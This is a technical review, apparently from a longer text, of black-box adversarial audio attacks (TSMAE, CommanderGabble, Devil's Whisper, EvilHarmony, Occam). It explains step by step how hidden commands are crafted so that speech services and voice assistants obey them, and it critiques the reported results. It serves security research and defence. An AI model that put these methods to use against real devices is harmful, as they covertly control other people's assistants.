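The researchers found cases of the last kind, which they call overcorrection. A toy calculation shows how a change of speed could cause it. Suppose the recogniser multiplies the acoustic and language models' probabilities for each phrase and picks the phrase with the larger product. At normal speed, the acoustic model gives "a picture" 0.9 and "the picture" 0.1, while the language model gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.27 and 0.05, so the recogniser picks the correct phrase. After the change of speed, the acoustic probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The acoustic model still ranks the correct phrase first,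 but the products are now 0.165 and 0.225, so the recogniser outputs "take the picture".

### Searching with a swarm

The attack in *Watch Your Speed* is called TSMAE, short for time-scale modification adversarial example. Its untargeted version alters the speed of one short segment. The attacker has to find, without gradients, which segment to alter and by how much.

The researchers used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs only a way to rank candidates. The program keeps a population of candidates, called particles, and treats each one as a moving point. Here, the point's position $z_i$ consists of a segment number and a speed factor. The search then runs as follows:

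1. The program scatters the particles at random.
2. It applies each particle's change to the original recording, sends the result to the recogniser and scores the transcript.
3. It stores the best position each particle has visited, $p_i$, and the best position any particle has visited, $g$.
4. It moves every particle towards both of these positions and returns to step 2.

The move in step 4 depends on the particle's velocity $v_i$:

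$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + c_1 r_1 (p_i - z_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - z_i), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + v_i.$$

The first term keeps the particle moving in its previous direction. The second pulls it towards its own best position, and the third towards the swarm's. The constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of each term. The program draws $r_1$ and $r_2$ at random between 0 and 1 for every move, so the particles explore different routes.

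As a toy example, suppose a recording contains "please call me back", and the attacker wants at least two word errors. Three particles start with zero velocity, and $c_1 r_1$ and $c_2 r_2$ are both 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Particle | Starting segment and speed | Transcript | Errors | Next segment and speed | Transcript | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1.2 | please call me back | 0 | 15, 1.4 | please call me back | 0 |
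| B | 20, 1.6 | please call me black | 1 | 20, 1.6 | not sent again | 1 |
| C | 44, 0.8 | please call me back | 0 | 32, 1.2 | please call Maybach | 2 |

B has the best score in the first round, so A and C each move halfway towards it. C is 24 segments after B and 0.8 slower, so it moves to segment 32 and speed 1.2. The transcript now has "Maybach" instead of "me back", which counts as two errors (a substitution and a deletion), and the search ends after five queries. If it had continued, the other particles would have moved towards C's new position.

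The swarm search works only if nearby positions tend to give similar results, which is a reasonable assumption because neighbouring segments often belong to the same sound. It also needs transcripts that differ. While every transcript is correct, all particles have the same score and the search is little better than random guessing. An untargeted attacker accepts any error, so the search ends at the first wrong transcript, before the scores can guide it. The untargeted attack therefore probably depends less on the swarm than on errors being common.

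### What TSMAE achieved

The researchers tested TSMAE on six recognisers: the open-source DeepSpeech and Sphinx, and the commercial services of IBM, Google, Baidu and iFlytek. Against DeepSpeech, the untargeted attack succeeded on 100% of recordings within 50 queries. Like the Kenansville attack, it needs few queries because the attacker adjusts very few numbers.

In the targeted version, the attacker starts from a harmless sentence that already resembles the command and looks for speeds that turn one into the other. The published examples for DeepSpeech show how close the resemblance has to be:

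| What people hear | DeepSpeech's transcript |
|---|---|
| An old pen of the doctor | Open the door |
| These durn red lights | Turn right |
| Next order | No |
| You eat salad | Yes |

"An old pen of the doctor" contains most of the sounds of "open the door" in the right order, so the attack mainly has to remove the rest. "You eat salad" likewise contains a "y" and an "s" with a suitable vowel between them. These sentences are odd but sound harmless, and the recordings contain no added noise that might make a listener suspicious.

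A targeted score can guide the search for longer than an untargeted one. For example, the attacker could count the character edits between the returned transcript and the command, so "open the doctor" would rank above "an old pen of the doctor". Many speed changes would still leave the transcript, and therefore the score, unchanged.

*Watch Your Speed* reports that the targeted attack is robust to changes in the recogniser's version and the source of the speech, and that both versions of TSMAE get past existing open-source defences. The latter result fits how TSMAE works, since a defence that looks for added noise would not find any.

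The researchers also woke an Amazon Echo by playing an altered recording of "an elector" through a small loudspeaker. This is a modest target, because "an elector" already sounds a bit like "Alexa" and the unaltered phrase might sometimes wake the device too. The maximum distance was more than 7 metres, but this doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Waking an assistant is also only the first step towards giving it a command.

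### CommanderGabble: rewriting a command and speaking it fast

Zhang and colleagues wanted to hide a real command from people, but speeding it up wasn't enough, because speech fast enough to confuse listeners usually confused the recogniser as well. They therefore rewrote the command before speeding it up, so that the recogniser's errors on fast speech would produce the original words.

The method looks up the command's phonemes in a pronunciation dictionary and picks out syllables made of a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, such as "cat". It then replaces each syllable with a real word that sounds similar. In an example from their conference talk, Zhang and colleagues take the syllables "rawd" and "cass" from "broadcast". "Rawd" isn't a word they can use, so they change its vowel to get "rode". A speech synthesiser then reads the new text, "rode Cass", aloud at high speed.

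The recogniser must return the original command from the resulting recording, and human listeners must fail to understand it. If either check fails, the program splits the words differently and tries again. In one early attempt, it kept only the second half of "open", and the recogniser returned "pen".

These syllables are a sound choice because they offer plenty of replacements. They are the most common type in English, and about 84% of the distinct words in a published list of Alexa commands contain one. The paper's second reason, that recognisers handle them better at high speed, has weaker support. The researchers played 100 words at five speeds and found that words with such a syllable more often produced a result, but they counted any text as a result, even if it was wrong.

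To choose a replacement vowel, the program compares how people form the two sounds: the height of the tongue, how far back it is, the rounding of the lips and the tension of the muscles. The similarity of two vowels is the number of features they share divided by the number of different features they have between them. If they agree on three of the four features, they share three and have five between them, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. Identical vowels score 1. (The paper describes the scale the other way round, with 0 for identical vowels, which contradicts its own formula.)

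### How often the recognisers recovered the command

For the over-the-line tests in *Evaluating Fast Speech Based Adversarial Audio Attack*, Zhang, Yang and Fang (2021) chose 100 common voice-assistant commands: 27 with one word, 26 with two or three, and 47 with four or more. They produced each command at 11 speeds, which gave 1,100 recordings. The targets were the speech APIs of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

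The attack disguised as many as 96 of the 100 commands. On average, the four services transcribed 90% of the adversarial recordings as the intended command. The rate was highest for commands of two or three words, at 95%, compared with 85% for single words and 87% for longer commands. When the researchers played the original commands at the same high speeds, the services transcribed only 28% correctly.

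The comparison between 90% and 28% probably overstates the benefit of the rewriting. The method had already searched for a phrase and a speed that worked, while the original command was tested at a speed that was not chosen for it. Trying the original at all 11 speeds and keeping the best result would have been fairer, and would also have shown how much of the gain comes from the search.

The over-the-air tests used 18 commands, six for each of three settings. In the household tests, a loudspeaker stood near the assistant. In the online meeting, a presenter's slide contained the audio, which reached the assistant through another participant's loudspeaker. In the car, the audio came from the car's own speakers with the engine running. The researchers played each recording ten times to Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft Cortana, and counted an attempt as successful if the assistant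 carried out the command. The success rates here are by attempt, and the figures for the car are averages of the paper's results for individual commands:

| Setting | Alexa | Google Assistant | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Online meeting | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| Car | 70% | 75% | 54% |

Cortana doesn't support one of the car commands, so its figure covers five. Across all settings and assistants, 450 of 530 attempts worked, or about 85%. The abstract's claim that the attack was "consistently successful for all 18 chosen commands" is true only in that each command worked some of the time. For example, "Enable tollway" worked on Cortana in four of ten attempts.

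Noise seems to be the main reason for the drop in the car, where the researchers measured about 60 dB. They report 15 to 20 dB indoors, which is closer to a recording studio than to a normal living room. The household results might be more like those from the car if a television were on or people were talking.

### What listeners understood

The group recruited 28 volunteers fluent in English, 18 of them native speakers of American English. The volunteers heard 21 adversarial recordings, covering the 18 commands and three wake words, mixed with the original phrases at the same speeds. Nobody told them the commands in advance, which kept them from hearing what they expected.

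Zhang and colleagues conclude from the listeners' error rates that no participant could understand any of the adversarial recordings. The word error rate and phoneme error rate were both above 0.5 for every recording, and at least 1 for more than half of them. A word error rate can exceed 1 because added words also count as errors. If a listener hears "enable toll" as "in a bot", the two substitutions and one insertion make three errors for two spoken words, a rate of 1.5.

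An error rate just above 0.5 is weak evidence that people understood nothing. A listener who caught only "turn", "off" and "light" in the command "turn off the light in living room" would miss four of seven words, for an error rate of 0.57, and still know what the command was. The researchers had also used 0.5 as the cut-off when they discarded recordings that listeners could follow, so their method was designed to produce recordings that met that standard. The results for recordings at 1 or above are more convincing. All the adversarial recordings were also harder to understand than the original phrases at the same speed, so the rewriting had an effect beyond the change in speed.

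People may notice a sped-up command even if they can't understand it. One of the group's slides shows a user who hears the gibberish and asks who is there. In a quiet home, a burst of fast speech followed by an assistant's reply would attract attention. The attack would be more useful when nobody is in the room, but then the attacker could play the command at normal speed.

### One recording, one recogniser

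The paper calls CommanderGabble a universal attack, and the method worked on every system tested, but a recording that fools one service rarely fools another. Zhang and colleagues found this while testing a defence that sends each recording to a second speech service and rejects it if the transcripts differ. The defence caught between 95% and 100% of the adversarial recordings, depending on the pair of services, so at most 5% produced the command on both.

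The defence caused no false alarms on the original commands at up to 1.9 times normal speed. That test used clean synthetic speech, on which good recognisers should agree. Accents, background noise and unusual names would make recognisers disagree more often, and a voice assistant that rejected every command they disagreed on would annoy its owners. Waiting for a second transcript also adds a delay.

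The researchers dismiss the more obvious defence, training recognisers on more fast speech, because suitable recordings are hard to collect. This objection is strange, since their own attack generates fast speech with a synthesiser, and attackers who build substitute recognisers change the speed of speech to produce training data. Such data can be risky if it comes from an untrusted source. *Speed Master* describes a backdoor attack on speaker recognition, in which someone tampers with training so that a change of speed later triggers a wrong identification.

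### How far speed can change a sentence

It is easy to cause some transcription error by changing speed, but no choice of speeds is likely to turn a phrase into a very different one, such as "good morning, everyone" into "open the door". A targeted attacker has many more options than in the Kenansville attack, where a single threshold controls the result. A three-second recording contains 150 segments of 20 milliseconds, so ten possible speeds for each segment give $10^{150}$ versions of the recording. However, nearly all of them contain the same sounds in the same order, shortened or stretched. Some sounds will disappear from the transcript, and others will turn into similar ones.

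TSMAE avoids this problem by choosing a carrier that suits the command. This works for an attacker who can write the sentence people will hear, but not for one who has to alter an existing song or someone else's speech. CommanderGabble allows a much wider choice of commands but doesn't disguise them as an innocent sentence. Carlini and Wagner had neither restriction and could encode up to 50 characters per second of audio, but they needed the recogniser's gradients.

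## A substitute recogniser paired with a stronger public one: Devil's Whisper

An attacker who can't get a service's gradients can instead craft audio on a surrogate model and try it on the service. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried this against Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and found that audio crafted on one public recogniser alone rarely worked. They then trained a small substitute for each service and computed the audio on the substitute and the public recogniser in turn. This let them hide commands such as "open my door" in songs and get voice assistants to carry them out.

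### Why one public model was not enough

The surrogate was Kaldi's ASpIRE Chain Model, a large recogniser that anyone can download. Several of the same researchers had already attacked it as a white box in *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which altered songs so that Kaldi transcribed them as commands. The altered songs also had some success when played over the air to a phone app made by iFlytek.

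For each frame of audio, Kaldi's neural network outputs a probability for each of a large set of numbered speech sounds, which are finer divisions of phonemes, whereas DeepSpeech outputs letters. The attacker runs an ordinary spoken command through Kaldi and notes the most probable sound in each frame. The word "open" might give the sequence 12, 12, 407, 88. The attacker then uses gradients to alter the song until the network gives the same sequence for it.

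When Chen and colleagues sent audio made this way to Google's speech API, it returned at most fragments such as "Hey Google" and "phone". The results on Amazon's API were even worse. The researchers therefore added random noise at each step, so that the audio would tolerate small disturbances, and added momentum to the gradient steps.

Momentum means that each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone. Let $J$ be a loss that measures how far the network's output is from the wanted sequence, and $x_t$ the recording after $t$ steps. For an attacker who wants to reduce $J$, the update is

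$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla J(x_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \text{clip}(\alpha\, g_{t+1}).$$

The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so large and small gradients count equally. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the clip function caps the change at a fixed maximum.

Suppose a recording has only two samples and $\mu = 1$. Three successive gradients, after the division, are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The running total goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.0, 0) and then (1.5, 0.5). The first sample is pushed steadily in one direction, while the pushes on the second partly cancel. Earlier research on images found that steadier steps produce adversarial examples that transfer better. A plausible reason is that a direction that keeps reversing reflects quirks of one model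 that another is unlikely to share.

Even with these changes, Google's model for spoken commands and short searches transcribed none of ten target commands, while its model for phone calls transcribed all ten. Kaldi's developers trained the ASpIRE model on telephone conversations, so it may be more similar to Google's phone-call model.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between the models' decision boundaries, the lines that separate recordings a model transcribes as the command from those it doesn't. Two good recognisers both transcribe a clearly spoken command correctly because it lies far from either boundary. A gradient attack changes a song only as much as it needs to for the surrogate to transcribe it as the command, so the result tends to lie just inside the surrogate's boundary, and the target may well transcribe it differently.

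### Imitating a service on ten phrases

A substitute that behaved like the target would solve this problem. On image services, earlier researchers had needed only about 800 queries to train a substitute whose adversarial examples fooled the target more than 90% of the time. Those images were handwritten digits, so there were only ten possible answers. A commercial speech service can return any sequence of words, and its provider has trained it on a huge private collection of speech, so a few thousand queries would not be enough to train a substitute that behaves like it.

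An attacker who wants to control a voice assistant cares about only a few commands, so the substitute only has to resemble the target on recordings of those commands. Chen and colleagues chose ten commands for each service, each beginning with the wake words of the company's assistant. IBM had no voice assistant device, so its ten targets were ordinary sentences, such as "Business is the activity of making money".

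The researchers had speech synthesisers from five services read the commands aloud in 14 voices. They then made many variants by changing the speed and adding white noise, sent these to the target, and kept only the variants that it transcribed correctly and with high confidence. They had noticed that recognisers differ in which altered recordings they can still handle. A toy example with "turn off the light" shows how this produces a different training set for each service:

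| Variant | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | correct, 0.97 | correct, 0.95 |
| Faster | correct, 0.91 | "turn of delight", 0.62 |
| Noisy | correct, 0.55 | correct, 0.88 |

If the researchers keep only correct transcripts with a score above 0.7, they train the substitute for A on the unaltered and faster variants, and the substitute for B on the unaltered and noisy ones. Training leaves out what the services returned for the rejected variants.

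For Google, the filtering left 4.6 hours of speech. Devil's Whisper reports about 1,500 queries, each with roughly 25 seconds of audio. A spoken command lasts only a few seconds, so each query presumably contained several variants. The figure also covers only the training data, not the queries the researchers made later while crafting the adversarial audio. It is therefore not directly comparable with the query counts of attacks that submit one short clip at a time and count every query.

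The substitutes were small Kaldi models with the default design of the Mini Librispeech recipe. Chen and colleagues mixed the filtered commands with about seven hours of ordinary speech, because a model trained on only ten phrases would fit those recordings too closely. They varied the amount of ordinary speech for the Microsoft substitute. The attack worked for eight of ten commands with one hour, and for all ten with three to 40 hours. The one-hour model also distinguished only 417 speech sounds, compared with 2,200 in the version the researchers used.

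Neither Kaldi model had words such as "Cortana", "WiFi" and "YouTube" in its dictionary. Retraining the language models would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers spelled the missing words with known ones that sound similar, such as "why fi" and "you too boo".

### Alternating between the models

To make adversarial audio, the program takes a fixed number of momentum steps on the large public model. If none of the recordings it tries on the target works, it takes the same number of steps on the substitute, starting from the last one. It then passes the substitute's last recording back to the public model and repeats the cycle, up to a set limit.

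Chen and colleagues use the public model, which was trained on far more speech, to build up the main acoustic features of the command. They then use the substitute to adjust the details to suit the target service. In one attack on Amazon Transcribe, the command was "clear notification". After one round on the public model, one on the substitute and another on the public model, the service returned "I don't". During the next round on the substitute, the transcript became "notification" between the 10th and 30th steps and "clear notification" between the 48th and 60th.

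The program could send every intermediate recording to the target, but this would be expensive and might look suspicious. It therefore waits a set number of steps between queries, and waits less when the transcript already contains some of the command. If the normal interval is $T$ steps and the last transcript contained $s$ words of the command, the next query comes after

$$T' = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{s+1} \right\rfloor$$

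steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With an interval of 12 and two matched words, the next query comes after 12/3 = 4 steps. An invented run for "open the door" could look like this:

| Step | Transcript | Matched words | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | I don't | 0 | 12 |
| 24 | the door | 2 | 4 |
| 28 | open the door | 3 | command found |

The program uses three queries instead of the 28 needed to check every step. It could still miss a recording that works only briefly between two checks, but the shorter intervals make this less likely when the command is close.

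A language model can turn a nearly correct sound into a different word, so the program compares how words sound instead of how they are spelled. It uses SoundEx, an old scheme for indexing surnames, which keeps a word's first letter and turns the following consonants into up to three digits. "Inter" and "Internet" both become I536, so they count as a match.

The rule needs only the transcript. It affects when the program queries the target but not the direction of the search, because all the gradients come from the two local models. While crafting the audio, the program uses the target only to check which recordings work, so a few queries can be enough. Taori and colleagues' genetic algorithm, by contrast, needed a score from the target for every candidate.

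The program also keeps going after its first success and saves every recording that works. Audio that fools a company's speech API may still fail on the company's device, so the attacker benefits from having several versions to try.

### Results in October 2019

Chen and colleagues compared the full method with momentum steps on the public model alone. The success rates are by command. For IBM, they simulated the over-the-air attack by playing the audio through a loudspeaker, recording it on a phone and sending the recording to IBM's speech API.

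| Target | Public model alone | Both models | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over the line** | | | |
| Google, phone calls | 10/10 | 10/10 | 12.0 dB |
| Google, commands | 0/10 | 10/10 | 9.4 dB |
| Microsoft Bing | 2/10 | 10/10 | 13.4 dB |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1/10 | 4/10 | 11.2 dB |
| IBM | 3/10 | 10/10 | 10.1 dB |
| **Over the air** | | | |
| Google Assistant | 4/10 | 10/10 | 9.0 dB |
| Google Home | 4/10 | 9/10 | 8.8 dB |
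| Microsoft Cortana | 2/10 | 10/10 | 10.6 dB |
| Amazon Echo | 0/10 | 10/10 | 12.1 dB |
| IBM, simulated | 3/10 | 10/10 | 7.9 dB |

Over the air, the average rose from 26% to 98%. The figures are nearly the same without the IBM simulation, at 25% and 97.5% for the four real devices. However, the alterations were strong, with about an eighth of the song's power at 9 dB.

The low result on Amazon Transcribe is probably due more to the service than to the attack. Transcribe failed to recognise even some of the plain synthesised commands, especially the word "Echo", while the Echo device always recognised them. The filter therefore left little material for Amazon, although the researchers accepted correct transcripts with any confidence score. When they played the audio that had failed on Transcribe to the Echo, they found a working recording for each of the ten commands. They suggest that the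 two products use different models, or that the Echo accepts a less certain match.

The threshold for success was low, since a recording counted if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. The paper also gives the number of successful plays for each command. From these counts, the average share of plays that succeeded was 40% on Google Assistant, 62% on Google Home (counting its one failed command as zero), 49% on Cortana and 59% on the Echo. An attacker who can play a song repeatedly might not mind failing half the time. The researchers worked in quiet meeting rooms and usually placed the loudspeaker 5 to 50 centimetres from the device, though one command reached an Echo from two metres.

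The choice of song also mattered. Chen and colleagues started with ten soft and popular songs. The two commands they tried worked in all ten, but they dropped five songs because the alteration was easier to hear in them. For every command, at least two of the remaining five songs worked. In a broader test, they took three seconds from the middle of each song in the Billboard Top 100 for one week in 2018 and tried to hide four commands in each clip, two for Microsoft's speech API and two for Google's. Each command worked in 56 to 60 of the 100 songs.

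Seven recordings also worked on Apple's Siri, which had no public speech API to imitate, though they later stopped working.

### Do both models matter?

The comparison with the public model alone leaves open whether the substitute could have done the job by itself, or whether any second model would have helped. Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities on Google, using four commands each time:

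| Method | Google's command API | Google Home |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 0/10 | 4/10 |
| Substitute alone, trained with 5,100 queries | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Public model alternating with a small model that did not imitate Google | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Public model alternating with the substitute | 10/10 | 9/10 |

The substitute in the second row learned from nearly 24 hours of filtered commands, about five times as much as the one in the full attack, but the extra data didn't make up for the missing public model. In the third row, the small model had the same design as the substitute but learned only from ordinary speech. Fooling two unrelated recognisers was therefore not enough to fool a third regularly.

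Each ablation tested only four commands, which is a small sample. Google Home obeyed none of the four in either ablation, although it obeyed four of ten commands made on the public model alone. Adding a second model probably didn't make the audio worse, since even with a true success rate of 40%, all four commands would fail about one time in eight. The difference on Google's speech API, between none or one in four and ten out of ten, is much harder to attribute to chance.

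The ablations don't quite show that imitating the target made the substitute useful. The small model in the third row lacked both Google's answers and the synthesised commands. The substitute may have helped mainly because its training data included "turn off the light" in many voices and at many speeds. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have trained a model on the same commands without filtering them, or on commands that a different company's service had accepted.

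Two other results suggest that exposure to the phrases accounts for at least part of the benefit. The substitute for Amazon was trained using Transcribe, which behaved very differently from the Echo, yet the full method raised the number of commands that worked on the Echo from none to all ten. Most of the recordings that worked on Siri came from attacks on Google, even though closely imitating one company's recogniser should not help much against another's.

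### Comparison with simply mixing in a voice

An attacker could instead mix a spoken command into a song with audio software. Chen and colleagues tested this on eight commands in July 2019. They made two mixes of each command, one loud enough to work about as often as their own attack audio and one at about the same SNR as that audio.

At a similar success rate, the simple mix had an average SNR of about 3 dB, compared with 11 dB for Devil's Whisper. The mixed-in voice therefore had about six times as much power relative to the song as the adversarial alteration. When the researchers matched the SNR instead, seven of the eight mixes failed in all ten plays. The exception was "take a picture", where the simple mix worked nine times out of ten and the adversarial audio worked five times. That command had the lowest SNR of the eight, 6.45 dB, so the voice was still fairly loud. Audio made with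 the original CommanderSong method never worked.

To find out what people heard, the group recruited 120 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 70 who passed a check that they were paying attention. For the comparison, it used the louder mixes, which fooled the devices about as often as the adversarial audio:

| Listeners' response | Devil's Whisper | Song with a voice mixed in |
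|---|---|---|
| Normal music | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| Music with noise | 66.4% | 3.2% |
| Someone talking | 16.1% | 93.9% |
| Recognised over half the command, one listen | 0% | 42.9% |
| Recognised over half the command, two listens | 1.4% | 64.7% |

The hidden commands were almost impossible to understand, but the alteration was easy to notice. More than four-fifths of the responses mentioned noise or talking, so the paper's remark that "a few participants" found the audio noisy or abnormal is a great understatement. The survey asked whether each song was weird, which may have made listeners more alert than usual. On the other hand, the researchers had chosen the songs partly because they hid the alteration well.

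SNR alone does not explain the listeners' answers. For "take a picture", the adversarial audio had a slightly lower SNR than the louder mix, yet 60% of listeners could identify the command in the mix and none could in the adversarial audio. A synthesised voice still sounds like a voice under music, whereas the gradient steps spread the command's features through the song in a form people mostly hear as noise.

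### Confidence scores, new phrases and an independent test

Devil's Whisper uses the target's confidence scores to help filter the training data and to choose which recordings to play to most of the devices. The momentum steps and the query rule work without scores, so a provider that stopped returning them would weaken the imitation but would not block the attack outright.

Zheng and colleagues tested this when they reran Devil's Whisper as a comparison for Occam, their own attack, which needs only the final transcript. They tried ten adversarial recordings on each of five services. Five recordings worked on Google and eight on Microsoft. For the text-only services of Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, the researchers left out the score filter, and three, four and seven recordings worked. (One passage of the paper implies that they dropped the filter everywhere, but the notes on the results limit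 this to the three services without scores.)

The average success rate over the five services was 54%, at an SNR of 9.2 dB. With scores, 13 of 20 recordings worked, and without them 14 of 30 did. The scores may have helped modestly, but the services differ in other ways too, and iFlytek without scores was easier to fool than Google with them.

The 54% isn't necessarily a failure to reproduce the original results, in which every command worked on Google's command model, because the two studies measured success differently. Zheng and colleagues calculated the share of recordings that worked, whereas Chen and colleagues needed only one success per command and could try several songs and many intermediate versions. The services may also have changed between the studies, and some of the commands were different. Zheng and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, but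 they don't seem to have given the older one too little training data. Their training set contained 6.8 hours of synthesised commands, more than the original attack used for Google.

The small vocabulary is a more basic restriction. A substitute trained on ten commands helps with those ten, and to add an eleventh, an attacker has to synthesise it, query the target again and retrain the model. Every new target service also needs its own substitute. *KENKU* describes training auxiliary models as inefficient and heavyweight, and several later attacks avoid it.

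Chen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the danger, because they left the substitutes' settings at the defaults. This is fair for the recognisers of 2019. But they also warn that even a small update to a recogniser can make previously successful audio fail, so the bound may not hold for later recognisers.

### EvilHarmony

Yuxuan Chen and Xuejing Yuan, who share first authorship of Devil's Whisper, returned to the problem of audible noise in a later attack, *EvilHarmony*. Shandong University lists it as a 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy paper with Yuan as first author. According to its project page, the attack is highly stealthy, and the researchers analysed which features matter in adversarial audio for commercial black-box recognisers.

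The commands are familiar from the earlier work, but not all the carriers are songs. In one sample, the carrier is a recording of two people debating, and Tencent's speech API transcribes it as "what is the weather". Commands are harder to hide in speech, because listeners are already paying attention to the words and there is no music to cover the alteration.

The tests cover six speech APIs and also include Chinese commands, such as "turn on the light" and "navigate home". One target is Alibaba's cloud service, whose published answers again include no confidence score. The researchers demonstrate the attack over the air on Google Assistant, the voice assistant on a Surface Pro 9 computer, and the voice input of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

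They reported the problem to the companies concerned. Google classed it as an abuse method with high impact and paid them $5,000, while Microsoft rated it low severity.

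## Searching with only the final transcript: Occam

The attacks on commercial services so far either aimed for any wrong transcript, relied on a suitable sentence or command, or trained a substitute recogniser for a few fixed phrases. Occam, which Zheng and colleagues presented in 2021, can target any phrase the service recognises, using only the final transcript. They named it after Occam's razor because it needs so little information. To compensate, it uses many queries, about 30,000 for each recording in most of their tests.

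### An objective without a slope

White-box attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's minimise a weighted sum of the distance from the carrier and a smooth loss, which falls as the recogniser's output gets closer to the target transcript. A decision-only attacker can't compute that loss, so Zheng and colleagues replace it with a penalty that is infinite if the service returns anything other than the target transcript and zero otherwise. When the service returns the target, the objective is therefore just the distance from the carrier. In the untargeted version, the penalty applies only when the transcript matches the carrier's.

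Estimating a gradient by changing one audio sample at a time doesn't work here, because a recording that misses the target has an infinite objective before and after the change. Among recordings that do produce the target, the objective's slope is just the slope of the distance, which the attacker can compute without any queries. Following it leads straight toward the carrier, and the command stops working along the way. Queries only help locate the point where it stops, and each one gives only a yes or no.

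Some decision-only methods construct their own smooth objective. The attacker picks a direction away from the carrier and uses binary search to find how far to go before the target transcript appears. This distance usually changes gradually with the direction, so the attacker can estimate a gradient from it, but each measurement requires its own binary search. Dong, Su and colleagues found this inefficient and searched the original objective directly in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019). Occam adapts their method to sound.

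### Starting from speech that already works

Zheng and colleagues start the search from a recording of a speech synthesiser reading the command, which the service transcribes correctly. They can't start from the carrier, the song that the attacker wants people to hear, because almost every recording near it has an infinite objective, and random changes would practically never produce "open the door". The synthesised speech has a finite objective, although a large one, because it sounds nothing like the song. The program then accepts a change only if the service still returns the command and the recording has moved closer to the song.

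Occam can only start from a synthesised command that the service already recognises. Amazon Transcribe failed to recognise some of the plain commands that Chen and colleagues synthesised for Devil's Whisper, so Occam would have had no starting point for those commands.

Occam first runs a binary search along the straight line between the speech and the carrier song, where every point is a mixture of the two. If the service still transcribes the command from an equal mixture, the program tries more song, and otherwise it tries more speech. After a few queries, it has a mixture with barely enough speech for the service to recognize the command. This resembles the voice-over-music mixes in the Devil's Whisper experiments, which needed an SNR of about 3 dB to work reliably on voice assistants. The rest of the attack is meant to improve on this mixture.

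As an example, suppose a recording has only two samples. An alteration is then a pair of numbers, the changes to the first and second samples. The carrier is at (0, 0) and the synthesised speech is at (16, 0). The service returns "open the door" whenever the first number plus twice the second is at least 10, but the attacker doesn't know this rule.

| Query | Alteration | Command returned? | Distance from carrier | What the program does |
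|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (16, 0) | yes | 16.0 | starts here |
| 2 | (8, 0) | no | 8.0 | goes back |
| 3 | (12, 0) | yes | 12.0 | keeps it |
| 4 | (10, 0) | yes | 10.0 | keeps it |
| 5 | (9, 0) | no | 9.0 | ends the binary search at (10, 0) |
| 6 | (8, −1) | no | 8.1 | discards it |
| 7 | (9, 2) | yes | 9.2 | keeps it |
| 8 | (7, 1) | no | 7.1 | discards it |
| 9 | (7, 3) | yes | 7.6 | keeps it |
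| 10 | (4, 3) | yes | 5.0 | keeps it |

The binary search gets stuck at a distance of 10, because the straight path to the carrier crosses the boundary there. The program then steps sideways and halves the distance within five more queries, which raises the SNR by 6 dB. The closest point that still works is (2, 4), at a distance of about 4.5.

The gain comes from changing the first sample less and the second one more. In this example, the second sample has twice as much influence on the transcript, and the program exploits this without inferring the rule. It can also save queries. After query 7, for example, it could reject (9, 3) without querying the service, because that point is 9.5 from the carrier and so is worse than the current one whatever the transcript.

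A real boundary is curved and has tens of thousands of dimensions. The program may reach a point from which no small step helps, even if a much better recording exists elsewhere.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) had already introduced a way to search along the boundary for images, called the boundary attack. It also starts from an input that already works, then repeatedly takes a random sideways step followed by a small step towards the original. It keeps a move only if the answer stays the same, and it adjusts the size of its steps but doesn't learn which directions tend to succeed.

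### Learning which steps succeed

Random steps work well enough in two dimensions, but in a five-second clip with 80,000 samples, nearly every random step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the carrier, and a perpendicular step increases the distance to it.

Suppose an unbiased step is a tenth as long as the distance to the carrier. In 80,000 dimensions, only about 1/283 of the step's length typically points towards or away from the carrier, since 283 is the square root of 80,000. The step brings the recording closer only if more than 1/20 of its length points towards the carrier, about 14 times the typical amount. Dong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that an unbiased step helps, and this bound shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions.

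They solve the problem by pulling every candidate towards the original. In Occam, the program draws the next candidate from a normal distribution, where $x$ is the carrier and $x^*$ the current recording:

$$x^*_{\text{new}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x^* + \mu(x - x^*),\; \sigma^2 C\big).$$

The term $\mu(x - x^*)$ is the pull towards the carrier, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random part, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape. The program increases $\mu$ after a success and reduces it after a failure, so it moves quickly towards the carrier while the command keeps working and more slowly when it doesn't.

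Occam sets $C$ with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a general method for optimising functions without gradients. In the standard form, described in *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014), the program draws several candidates from a normal distribution each round. It then moves the distribution's centre towards the best ones and changes $C$ to make steps like the successful ones more likely. Occam uses a simpler variant that compares the current recording with one new candidate at a time and keeps the better one.

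Each candidate is a variation on the current recording, shifted slightly towards the carrier. At first, every sample varies by the same amount on average. If changes to some samples keep succeeding, the program tries larger changes to those samples.

A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of samples, which makes 6.4 billion entries for our clip. Zheng and colleagues follow the face recognition attack in simplifying it to its diagonal, which leaves one variance per sample. After each successful random step $z$, the program updates a running record of past successes, $P$, and then the variance $C_{ii}$ of each sample $i$:

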